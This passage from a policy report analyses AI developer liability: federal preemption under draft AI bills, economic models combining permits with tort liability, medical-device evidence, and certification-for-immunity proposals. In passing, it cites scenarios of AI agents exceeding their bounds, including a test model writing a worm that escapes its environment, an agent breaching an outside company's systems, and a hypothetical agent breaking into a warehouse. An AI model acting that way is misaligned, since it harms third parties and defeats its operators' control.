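**Approval by a private verifier.** A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would judge whether Larkspur's safety practices were adequate, but Larkspur would not have to follow all of its advice. A verdict about passwords therefore probably would not contradict any federal requirement. Larkspur's best argument would come from *Geier*. If the Commerce Department had deliberately licensed verifiers with different methods to learn which worked best, a jury that treated one method as the only careful one would undermine that plan. But unless the department had stated that purpose when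 it wrote the rules, a court would probably follow *Williamson*.

**Filing a safety plan.** Larkspur would write the plan and the government would only receive it, so filing it would not preempt the warehouse's claim. The warehouse could use any promise in the plan that Larkspur had broken. *Buckman* might block a claim that Larkspur deceived the Commerce Department, but it would not protect Larkspur if the plan had misled the warehouse directly.

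### What the AI bills would displace

Whether a federal bill would bar lawsuits under state law depends more on its wording than on how strict its safety rules are. Most of the bills' preemption clauses address state AI statutes, and none would clearly bar an ordinary suit for damages against a developer.

| Proposal | State AI regulation | Suits for damages against a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Displaced if it specifically regulates model development | Expressly kept under the common law |
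| FRONTIER Act (July) | Displaced on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Probably kept as generally applicable law |
| FRONTIER Act (November summary) | Displaced only where weaker than the federal rules | Probably kept |
| AEGIS draft | Displaced on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | No reported limit |
| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act draft | Stronger laws kept | Probably kept |

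The June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) would stop states from enforcing any "law or regulation specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a suit over a boat propeller without a guard, the Supreme Court held that the similar phrase "a law or regulation" did not cover common-law claims. The draft also preserves "any remedy existing under the common law of any State", which removes most remaining doubt that such claims would survive. The bar on state laws would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

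A defendant might argue that the word "existing" limits the protection to remedies available in 2026 and excludes any doctrine that a state court adopts later, such as Ramakrishnan's rule for AI malfunctions. The more natural reading is that the word covers whatever remedies the common law provides when someone sues, but deleting it would avoid the argument. A new state statute making developers strictly liable would not be common law, so it would have to qualify for the draft's separate protection for state laws that apply to activities upon or after a model's deployment.

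It is less clear how much regulation the draft would displace. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". He expects courts to consider a state law's effects as well as its text. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouse operations, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, a state rule for chatbot operators could be preempted if the only way to comply was to retrain the model.

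Bullock thinks the draft bill would almost certainly displace parts of AI laws in Texas and Colorado, as well as the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. He calls its federal safety rules the best yet proposed but thinks the bill as written would be harmful overall, mainly because it would also block future state laws. Displacing the existing laws would affect lawsuits indirectly, because a plaintiff could no longer use a breach of one to prove negligence.

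The draft does give a licensed verifier immunity from tort claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had reviewed. The one exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A business that lost its computer systems in a cyberattack could not sue the verifier, even for willful misconduct. According to Bullock, only the uncertain prospect of tort liability discourages companies from hiring rubber-stamp auditors under Illinois's law. Because it limits these suits, the draft would rely more on officials to police verifiers. Rep. Lori Trahan's summary of the July FRONTIER bill mentions no such immunity.

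Section 9(b) of the July FRONTIER Act, the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, uses broader words. States could not adopt or enforce any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The section does not mention tort or common law. The word "requirement" is risky because, after *Riegel*, courts normally take it to include tort duties.

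The savings clause should still protect most suits because it preserves generally applicable requirements that do not target AI developers, and the duty to take reasonable care applies to everyone. *Riegel* did not involve such a clause. Trahan's summary also describes section 9 as aimed at state frontier-safety statutes. The warehouse's claim about the password would fall outside the three areas anyway, since it concerns the agent's design.

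A claim that Larkspur should have warned the public about its tests for catastrophic risk would be a closer case. Larkspur could argue that a verdict would create a new duty to disclose, and the plaintiff would answer that every seller has a duty to warn. A sentence preserving common-law claims, like the one in the June draft, would make the claim much more likely to survive, but it would not rule out implied preemption, as *Geier* shows.

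Section 9 would probably also prevent states from running their own permit programs for catastrophic risk. Its definition of outside auditing covers assessments of whether a developer has complied with a requirement to get "other approval" before releasing a model. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Utah's failed HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days, and publish child protection plans for popular chatbots. Section 9(b) would bar the first two requirements, but the exception for minors would probably save the third.

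Trahan's new summary, from November, replaces this clause with "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). State laws more protective than the federal rules would survive. A floor fits tort law well, since a jury that expects more care than the regulator did is requiring more protection. But a floor would not fully rule out the result in *Geier*, because the federal car standards in that case were also minimum standards by law. Someone would also have to decide what counts as "more protective", for example if a state required faster incident reports but accepted less detail in them.

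Anthropic's draft bill, AEGIS, would override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and critical-incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Baker Botts lists the same subjects, and neither account reports a bar on suits for damages. AEGIS and FRONTIER's emergency section would both limit which federal officials may halt a model, but an award of damages does not halt a model.

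Some senators have discussed a trade that might affect victims more. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, negotiators in September 2026 were considering a federal "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, along with a bar on states enforcing their own laws about some of those risks. If Congress let only the government enforce the federal duty and also displaced state negligence law, a victim could be unable to sue a developer that had clearly breached the duty.

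### Is one national rule worth it?

Supporters of preemption usually argue that companies can't follow fifty sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

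The argument for preempting state law is stronger for reporting rules than for tort suits. Filing the same incident report on three different forms adds little safety, whereas a verdict in one state usually requires the developer to pay one victim and leaves it to decide what to change. Repeated verdicts do put pressure on a design, as Scalia pointed out in *Riegel*. He therefore trusted the agency that had studied the product, but a new AI regulator with unreliable tests would not yet deserve that much trust. It would probably be closer to the agency described in *Wyeth*, with few staff and a changing product whose dangers often appear after release.

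### Preemption without Congress

The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without a statute. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the FTC voted on July 1, 2026, to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado replaced its act with a milder one before any court ruled.

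*Wyeth* gives states and plaintiffs a good argument against statements of this kind. In 2006 the FDA declared in the introduction to a drug-labeling rule that its approval preempted most suits over inadequate warnings. The Supreme Court gave the declaration no weight, partly because the FDA had not let states comment on it and had reversed its long-standing view. The FTC did invite comments, so the first objection may not apply. But a court would still look for a federal rule that the state law contradicts, and no federal statute yet sets general safety requirements for AI models.

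## Do permits and liability together control risk better than either alone?

Economists who have modeled the question mostly answer yes, provided that the firm faces enough liability to change its behavior and the permit sets only a minimum standard. There is less evidence from real industries, and the best of it comes from medical devices.

### What favors each tool

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, laid the groundwork in two papers published in 1984. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) identifies four factors in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

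Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, so it works well when the firm understands the risk better than officials do. Shavell's example is someone chopping down a tree in the backyard, since no agency could know how likely that tree is to hit the neighbor's garage. Regulation does better when officials have knowledge that firms lack, such as findings from epidemiological research. With AI, who knows more depends on the risk. Larkspur knows its agent better than any regulator would, but intelligence officials may know more about who is trying to steal its weights.

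A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has no financial reason to worry about the part it can't pay for. Shavell mentions hotel fires and collapsing dams as examples. Liability also gives firms less reason to be careful when victims can't trace their injury to its source, as with many cancers, or when each victim loses too little to sue.

Liability costs less to administer than permits, because officials must check compliance whether or not anyone gets hurt, while courts act only after an accident. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) formalized this point. If one in 200 businesses using an AI system causes harm in a given year, inspectors would have to visit all 200 to enforce a rule that a court could enforce by examining one. The advantage is much smaller for frontier developers, since there are only a handful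 to inspect.

### Shavell's model of joint use

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell modeled the first three factors mathematically. A firm spends an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident, though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm h, which varies by firm. Each firm knows its own h, but the regulator knows only the distribution of h across firms. Society does best when each firm minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm.

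Under liability alone, victims sue with probability q and the firm can pay at most its assets y, so it minimizes x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. The firm takes too little care if victims might not sue or if the harm could exceed its assets. But more dangerous firms still take more care than safer ones, up to the point where the harm exceeds their assets.

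Under regulation alone, a regulator that can't tell how risky each firm is sets one standard, suited to a firm of average risk. Safer firms then spend too much on precautions and more dangerous firms too little.

When permits and liability both apply, each firm takes the level of care the permit standard requires or the level the threat of a lawsuit makes worthwhile, whichever is higher. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of lawsuits keeps the most dangerous firms from taking less care in response.

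Shavell illustrated this with firms whose accidents would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, with each multiple of $1,000 in that range equally likely. Without liability, a regulator would require each firm to spend $86.12 on care.

| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better tool if used alone | Best standard if both apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
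| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first case, the standard affects only firms whose accidents would cost less than about $13,000, and the rest do more than it requires. In the last case, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard, so liability adds nothing. If victims always sued and firms could always pay, liability alone would be best.

AI harms probably fall at different points in this table. Larkspur could pay for the warehouse's spoiled vaccine, so lawsuits over accidents of that size give it a reason to take more precautions than its permit requires. A catastrophe costing hundreds of billions of dollars is closer to the last row, where nearly all of the risk reduction comes from the permit.

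Shavell also considered a risk that the regulator understands and firms do not. If the true harm is $10,000 greater than firms expect, the best standard in the first case rises from $70 to $81. If it is $10,000 less, there should be no standard, because firms already take enough care. This result assumes that the regulator can't tell firms what it knows. An AI agency might be in that position if it learned from classified sources that a foreign government was about to steal a model's weights.

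### When firms can't predict the court's standard

Shavell's case for using regulation and liability together is that some firms escape lawsuits or can't pay for the harm they cause. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that combining the two can help even if every victim sues and every firm can pay, because a firm choosing its precautions doesn't know what standard of care a court will apply after an accident.

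Suppose the right amount of care costs $10 million a year and leaves $4 million a year in expected harm. At that level, the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. Suppose also that the firm thinks a court might require any amount of care from zero to $20 million, with every amount equally likely. If the firm spends $10 million, it has a 50 percent chance of losing a lawsuit, so preventing a dollar of harm saves it only 50 cents in expected damages. Spending another $1 million would also cut its chance of losing by 5 percentage points, which is worth $200,000, or 20 cents per dollar. The last dollar of care therefore saves the firm only 70 cents, so it spends less than $10 million.

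The result reverses if the firm can predict the court's standard more closely. If it expects the court to demand between $9 million and $11 million of care, spending another $1 million cuts its chance of losing by 50 percentage points. The last dollar spent on care saves the firm $2.50 in expected liability, so it spends more than $10 million.

A permit changes the firm's expectations by ruling out the lowest standards a court might apply. If the permit requires $6 million of care, the first firm expects a court to demand between $6 million and $20 million. At $10 million of care, the last dollar the firm spends now saves it exactly one dollar, so it spends the right amount. A permit that required the full $10 million would make it spend more than that, since a court might still demand greater care. Kolstad and colleagues conclude that when firms also face negligence suits, the permit should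 generally require less care than society wants them to take, a result they call startling.

By the same reasoning, a permit standard does harm if fear of lawsuits already makes firms too cautious and the standard raises their care further. Kolstad and colleagues expected firms to take too little care where the law was very uncertain, and gave the example of genetic engineering, then a new technology. AI is now in a similar position, because courts have decided few cases about general-purpose models. The case for strict permit conditions may weaken as precedents accumulate.

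Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment also titled *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needs one more premise, which they call mild. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives a separate reason to use both tools. Money can't fully compensate for death or serious injury, so negligence law alone leaves inefficiencies that safety rules may correct.

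### Two models of AI regulation

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the economists Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, applies similar reasoning to AI. Its main result changed in a later version of the paper. The 2023 version considers a developer that chooses how novel to make an AI system. A more novel system is more useful, but its harm to the public is harder to predict. The developer can first try the system on a small group of users, which reveals exactly how harmful it is. The developer suffers from the harm like any other member of the public but ignores what everyone else suffers.

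With approval alone, officials can reject a system whose trial reveals too much harm, but the developer still ignores the harm that approved systems do to other people. The developer therefore designs riskier systems than society would want.

Liability alone controls the risk if the developer has enough money to pay for all the harm. If it can pay no more than its revenue, it releases some systems to everyone when it should have tried them on a few users first, because it would pay for only part of the harm from a disaster. Requiring trials while keeping the developer liable solves this. Once a trial has shown that a system is very harmful, damages would take all the revenue from selling it, so the developer withdraws it without an official having to refuse approval. The main drawback is delay for systems that were safe enough to release at once, which Guerreiro and colleagues consider small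 because trials take up little of a product's life.

The result depends on trials revealing all the harm and on victims being able to recover damages for all of it, up to the developer's revenue. Neither condition is likely to hold for the worst AI risks. A trial with a few thousand honest users would not show what a terrorist could do with the system.

Guerreiro and colleagues' May 2026 version concluded instead that mandatory trials followed by official approval achieve the best possible outcome. In this version, developers are more optimistic than the public about the risks, and trials reduce the uncertainty without removing it. Liability fails even when developers can pay, because a developer convinced that its system is harmless doesn't expect to pay anything. A tax based on each developer's optimism could correct for this, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

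The two versions differ partly because the later one starts with a system that the developer has already designed. In the first version, approval fell short because the developer could respond to the requirement by building something riskier, and the later version rules that out. The later version also measures success by the regulator's beliefs about risk, so it assumes that the regulator is right. Together, the two versions suggest that approval works well against overconfident developers but less well against risky design choices made before review. An actual permit program would have to deal with both, which is a reason to keep liability.

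### A worked example

Suppose a small AI developer sells an agent that controls equipment in chemical plants. Without precautions, the agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident costing $1 billion. The developer could pay at most $200 million.

Two precautions are available. A control room with staff who can halt the agent costs $5 million a year and cuts the chance of an accident to 0.2 percent. A change in how the agent checks sensor readings costs another $1 million a year and cuts the chance to 0.05 percent, but it works only if the control room exists. An inspector can see whether there is a control room, but only the developer's engineers know the sensor change is possible, so officials can't write it into the permit.

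Both precautions are worth their cost. The control room prevents $8 million of expected harm a year and the sensor change prevents $1.5 million.

Under liability alone, the developer buys neither precaution, because it considers only the $200 million it could lose. The control room would save it $1.6 million a year and cost $5 million. The two precautions together would save it $1.9 million and cost $6 million.

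A permit that requires the control room prevents most of the harm. The sensor change would then save the developer only $300,000 a year, so it still isn't worth $1 million to the developer. This matches the last row of Shavell's table, where the firm's liability is too small to make it do more than the standard requires.

The developer would make the sensor change if it were responsible for at least $667 million of the harm. One way to do this is to require insurance for the $800 million it can't pay itself. If the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims, the policy costs $1.6 million a year without the sensor change and $400,000 with it. The developer would save $1.2 million in premiums and $300,000 in its own expected losses, so it would spend the $1 million on the change.

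| Rules | What the developer buys | Yearly chance of an accident | Yearly cost of precautions and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Neither | 1% | $10 million |
| Permit, with liability up to $200 million | Control room | 0.2% | $7 million |
| Permit, liability and risk-priced insurance | Both | 0.05% | $6.5 million |
| Permit as a full defense | Control room | 0.2% | $7 million |

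If the permit is a full defense, the developer owes victims nothing as long as it runs the control room. The insurer then has no claims to pay, so it has no reason to offer a discount for the sensor change, and the developer has no financial reason to make the change.

The insurance result holds only if the insurer can verify the sensor change. If it charges every developer the same premium, the developer again saves only $300,000. An insurer may learn more than an inspector, because a developer that wants a discount has a reason to show the insurer its engineering. The insurer must also sell enough coverage. If it sold only $300 million, the sensor change would save the developer $750,000, which is too little.

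The example assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that took both precautions would owe nothing after an accident. Without insurance, the sensor change would therefore save the developer $400,000, which is still less than the change costs. In principle, an insurer that could set premiums to reflect both precautions would lead the developer to take both without a permit. The permit protects the public if the insurer sets the wrong premium, and it gives the government a convenient way to require the insurance.

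### Evidence from medical devices

The 2008 *Riegel* ruling is a natural test of what happens when approval displaces liability, because it protected devices with premarket approval but not those the FDA had only cleared. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) compared FDA approvals in high-risk and low-risk product categories before and after the ruling. Approvals rose in the high-risk categories relative to the low-risk ones, which suggests that manufacturers responded to their new protection. Doctors' treatment choices also changed, in a way consistent with liability shifting from manufacturers to doctors.

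The increase could be good or bad for patients. Manufacturers may have introduced useful devices they had kept off the market for fear of lawsuits, or they may have become more willing to sell dangerous ones. A count of approvals can't distinguish between these explanations. The change in doctors' behavior has a clearer lesson for AI. If a permit protected Larkspur but not the hospital running its agent, injured people would sue the hospital, which has less control over the agent's design.

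Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied the effect of lawsuits themselves, using data on 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. They matched the companies' FDA applications with multidistrict litigation, the procedure in which one federal judge handles many similar cases. During this litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, a defendant was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new product in the same category. Applications from its competitors in that category also fell, but by less.

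The drop in applications did not extend to other product categories, even technologically similar ones, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. The companies did not file fewer patents, and their patents dealt with safety more often. Devices they introduced during or after the litigation were also safer, judging by reports of deaths and injuries.

Companies under litigation might have introduced fewer new products for other reasons, such as a badly designed product. Galasso and Luo addressed this with two changes that affected how often companies were sued but not, they argue, how good their products were. The first was *Riegel*, after which lawsuits over the protected devices fell. The second was an FDA system that collected injury reports for about 100 product categories between 1999 and 2019 without publishing them. Companies were sued more often when lawyers could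 see the reports. In both tests, litigation still reduced the number of new products.

A maker of pacemakers could recover from a 40 percent slowdown lasting seven years, but in AI that slowdown might cover several generations of models. Developers might also delay safety improvements during a lawsuit, because plaintiffs in some states can use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. A permit law could reduce this problem by barring plaintiffs from using safety updates as evidence of fault.

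Earlier studies that Galasso and Luo review do not show that liability generally discourages innovation. Among large American firms in the 1980s, those with higher liability insurance premiums spent more on research. States that reduced doctors' exposure to lawsuits later had fewer medical device patents than other states. But liability did serious damage when it fell on a supplier instead of the manufacturer. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants. Large suppliers then withdrew from the market, and innovation in many other permanent implants fell sharply. An AI developer that earned little from a medical product built on its model might also withdraw to avoid lawsuits.

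None of these findings shows whether patients suffered more injuries because *Riegel* protected manufacturers, which is what a legislature considering a similar rule for AI would most want to know.

### Tort law before and after a permit statute

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argue that tort law should fill the gap until Congress regulates frontier AI and should remain in place afterward. They consider tort law the weaker tool and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one, but tort law is available now. If researchers testing a model had it write a computer worm that escaped the test environment and spread, the developer could face lawsuits under current law.

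Liability can cover precautions that regulators have not thought of, because a court examines each case after the harm. It gives developers a reason to follow regulations that officials can't easily check, since a breach would also make them liable for damages. It also rewards developers who do more than the rules require, like the one in the example who made the sensor change.

Liability alone can fail to control risk. A victim whose bank password was stolen may never learn that an AI system helped the thief. Courts may limit damages after an enormous disaster because they consider the liability unfair. Some harms, such as election interference, may not injure any one person in a way that tort law recognizes. Lawsuits also take years, and most end in settlements that set no precedent.

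Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that if only the fear of lawsuits restrains developers, the companies that most underestimate their models' dangers will release them most eagerly. This resembles the problem of optimistic developers in the 2026 economic model. Regulators can require precautions from every developer, however confident it is.

They are wary of protecting developers from liability in return for following a standard. Such a shield would remove the reason to exceed the standard, and safety practices might stop improving across the industry while the field is still young. A shield does less harm when officials already know the best precautions, so the case for one should improve as testing matures.

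### The case against using both

Under a combined system, a developer could pay for everything its permit requires and then pay damages because a jury decided it should have done more. Suppose the chemical-plant developer earns $6.2 million a year before paying for safety, and its customers gain another $10 million. With the control room and liability up to $200 million, its expected costs are $5.4 million, so it stays in business. With both precautions and full insurance, its expected costs are $6.5 million, so it closes. This rule would have improved safety by $500,000 a year, but it instead eliminates a product with a net benefit of $9.2 million.

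Van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge that liability can discourage developers whose products benefit people who don't pay for them. On the double burden of permits and liability, they argue that a developer can already use its compliance as evidence of reasonable care. That helps in negligence cases but much less under strict liability. Another possible answer, based on Shavell's model, is to make the permit's requirements less demanding because liability also applies. Legislators who want to reduce the burden can therefore either ease the permit's requirements or shield developers from liability. Easing the requirements is better when developers know more than officials about how to make their systems safe.

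Jurors judge an accident in hindsight, which makes it look easier to predict than it was. Courts may judge new technology especially harshly. In an experiment that Galasso and Luo describe, judges preferred older products with familiar dangers to new products with uncertain ones, even when the new products were safer on average. If Larkspur's testers ran 10,000 trials and saw one strange result, a jury might treat it as an obvious warning.

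The model from Kolstad and colleagues supports this objection. A firm that expects juries to be too harsh will take too much care, and a permit that raises its care further will add to the waste. The best response is probably to give approval more weight when officials examined the risk at issue in the lawsuit, as Geistfeld proposes. Shielding firms from liability for risks officials never considered would go much further than needed to solve the problem of hindsight.

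A regulator may be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it oversees. Guerreiro and colleagues call this a significant risk for AI, although their model leaves it out. Capture could make permits weak, or so burdensome that only the largest developers can get them. Lawsuits provide some protection against weak permits, because companies find it harder to influence many judges and juries than one agency, but they don't protect against permits that keep competitors out.

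Companies can still lobby legislatures to limit lawsuits or ask federal officials to support preemption. *Preemption and Regulatory Failure*, a law review article that uses medical devices to argue against relying on regulation alone, criticizes officials for helping companies avoid tort liability. If a permit is a full defense to liability, regulatory capture becomes more profitable, because a company that persuades officials to approve a dangerous model is also protected from lawsuits by the people it injures.

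## Which proposals offer protection from lawsuits in exchange for approval?

Several proposals would protect an AI developer from some lawsuits if it passes an outside review or publishes safety information. Most make the certificate or disclosure optional and offer the protection as the reason to take part. They differ in what the developer must do, who checks it, which lawsuits the protection stops, what ends the protection, and who bears the losses the developer no longer pays for. No AI proposal of this kind has become law with its protection intact, but the United States has run a similar program for anti-terrorism products since 2002.

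### The SAFETY Act of 2002

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, makers of security equipment feared that victims of a later attack would sue them if, for example, a bomb detector missed a bomb. The U.S. Congress responded with the *SAFETY Act* (2002), under which the Department of Homeland Security reviews a seller's product and can limit the seller's liability. Officials consider whether the product is useful and effective, whether the seller faces extraordinarily large or unquantifiable claims from third parties, and whether companies would be unlikely to deploy the product without protection.

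The seller of an approved product must carry liability insurance, and its liability for a terrorist attack cannot exceed the required coverage (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The department may not require so much insurance that the cost would unreasonably distort the product's price, according to FindLaw's *SAFETY Act Provides Sweeping Liability Limitations for Qualified Anti-Terrorism Products and Services*. Victims cannot collect punitive damages, and courts subtract what victims receive from other sources, such as their own insurance. If the department requires $100 million of coverage and victims prove $400 million of losses, the seller does not have to pay the other $300 million.

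The most useful products can also receive a higher approval, called certification. Courts then presume that the seller has the government contractor defense, which the Supreme Court recognized in 1988 for companies that build military equipment to government specifications. Haynes Boone's *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act* describes this defense as a complete defense to product liability claims. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption only by proving that the seller acted fraudulently or with willful misconduct in giving the department information. The other protections last five to eight years, and the seller can renew them.

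The program started slowly. By the end of February 2004, companies had filed 18 full applications and the department had approved none, according to American City & County's *Anti-Terrorism Contractors Get Liability Relief*. A Federal Bar Association article (2008) called the department's record "uneven at best". No court had tested the protections by the end of 2015, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015).

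A court test of the SAFETY Act seemed likely after a gunman fired on a Las Vegas concert in 2017. MGM Resorts, which owned the concert grounds and the hotel he fired from, argued that the Act barred victims' claims because the concert's security contractor held a certification under it. MGM sued more than 1,000 victims to establish this, then agreed to settle for $800 million before any judge had ruled on the argument.

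The act is a limited precedent for AI. It applies only to claims over terrorist attacks, for which the attackers are mostly to blame. Congress also wanted to encourage products that companies might otherwise have kept off the market, whereas frontier developers already sell their models without special protection. An AI law could still borrow the insurance requirement, which leaves victims some money to collect when the law limits what a company owes.

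### Scherer's certified and uncertified AI

In 2016, lawyer Matthew Scherer made the first full proposal to connect AI certification with tort rules, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Under his proposal, a federal agency would test AI systems and certify safe ones, but companies could still sell uncertified systems. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence. Companies would be strictly liable for harm from an uncertified system, and the victim could collect full damages from any company that developed, distributed, sold or operated it. That company could then seek reimbursement from the others.

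Suppose Larkspur's agent breaks into the warehouse and spoils $4 million of vaccine. If the agency had certified the agent, the warehouse would have to prove that Larkspur or the hospital was careless. Without certification, the warehouse could collect the whole $4 million from the hospital, even if the hospital had set up and supervised the agent properly. Hospitals would therefore want to see a certificate before buying.

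Most claims against AI developers already require proof of carelessness or a defect, so Scherer's certificate would give developers little protection they lack today. The incentive to apply comes mainly from the harsher rule for uncertified developers. A certified developer would still be liable for its own negligence, so it would still have a reason to exceed the agency's standards.

An applicant would submit its source code and test results. The agency would run its own tests and could limit a certificate to certain settings. Developers would be exempt from strict liability while testing systems in a closed environment, which might mean computers with no network connection. OpenAI's test that led to the Hugging Face breach would probably not have qualified for the exemption, because the agent reached an outside company's systems.

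Companies often change software after certification. Under Scherer's plan, a judge would decide before trial when the system stopped matching its certified version. Companies responsible for the system up to that point would keep their protection, and those responsible afterward would face strict liability. A developer would also lose protection if it sold the system to a distributor without a contract forbidding changes.

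Larkspur updates its agent constantly, and the rule could discourage it from installing security fixes, because installing one before the agency certified it would expose Larkspur to strict liability. Scherer suggests a faster review for new versions, similar to the one for generic drugs. Approving some changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices, would probably work better.

Scherer would also let victims of certified systems claim unpaid damages from a fund when every responsible company is insolvent. The agency would run the fund with fees or money from Congress. He says a stricter system, like the FDA's approval of drugs, might be necessary if AI poses a catastrophic risk.

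### Ball's private certificates

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adapts Hadfield and Clark's proposal for regulatory markets but makes participation optional. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer that met one body's standards and passed its yearly audits would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

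The immunity would not cover developers who had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful, and civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply. Ball also excludes harm from a developer's own use of its models from the immunity, so strangers could still sue a developer if its model escaped from a test and defrauded them. Certification would therefore not have protected OpenAI from lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach.

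The outcome is less clear when a customer's agent misbehaves without anyone intending harm. If the hospital lists a server it shares with the warehouse and the agent goes further than the hospital expected, the warehouse would call that a malfunction, for which Larkspur has no immunity. Larkspur would call the hospital's mistake misuse. Whether it counts as malfunction or misuse would determine whether the warehouse could recover anything from Larkspur without proving gross negligence, recklessness or deceit.

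Ball argues that an AI developer resembles a phone company, which fraud victims cannot sue just because the fraudster used a telephone. Providers of widely used technologies need this protection, he says, because people can misuse such technologies in endless ways. Negligence usually depends on whether a harm was foreseeable, and almost any misuse of general intelligence is foreseeable. He also expects victims to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. In his view, Anthropic would be the easiest target for a lawsuit, however little it had contributed to the harm.

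The phone comparison works better for ordinary fraud than for dangerous requests. A phone company does not normally listen to calls, but Larkspur can train its agent to refuse to attack a power grid and can watch for customers who keep trying. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. Under his plan, the private body would have to make sure that a developer did this well, because most victims of careless monitoring could not sue.

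To discourage leniency, Ball would let the commission revoke a private certifier's license for negligence. Every developer that certifier had approved would then lose immunity, including those that had done nothing wrong. Larkspur would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier that approved careless competitors. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and officials might hesitate to use it because it could expose several leading developers to lawsuits at once over a certifier's mistake about one of them.

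### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

The original March 2025 version of SB 813, a California bill from State Senator Jerry McNerney, offered a broader shield than Ball's proposal. The state attorney general would have chosen private certifiers. Anyone sued for injury or property damage would have had a full defense if the AI model or application was certified when the injury occurred, unless they had acted intentionally. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill and hoped to become a certifier.

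To illustrate the problem, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that runs self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems with its certified software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the software's developer. The committee's staff added that the company would have a reason not to investigate safety problems, because evidence that it knew about them might show intent.

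Consumer lawyers and business groups both opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical expertise to choose certifiers. Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a company could already tell a jury it had followed good standards, and saw no reason to protect a company whose standards were bad.

In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the judge found to contradict it. This protection is weak, because a plaintiff suing for negligence has to produce such evidence anyway. The presumption would have mattered mostly where a jury could infer carelessness from the accident itself, as under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule.

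By January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption, according to the versions on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the remaining provisions on September 9. The law, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations. Developers do not have to hire one. The organizations may charge market rates, but their pay may not depend on the result.

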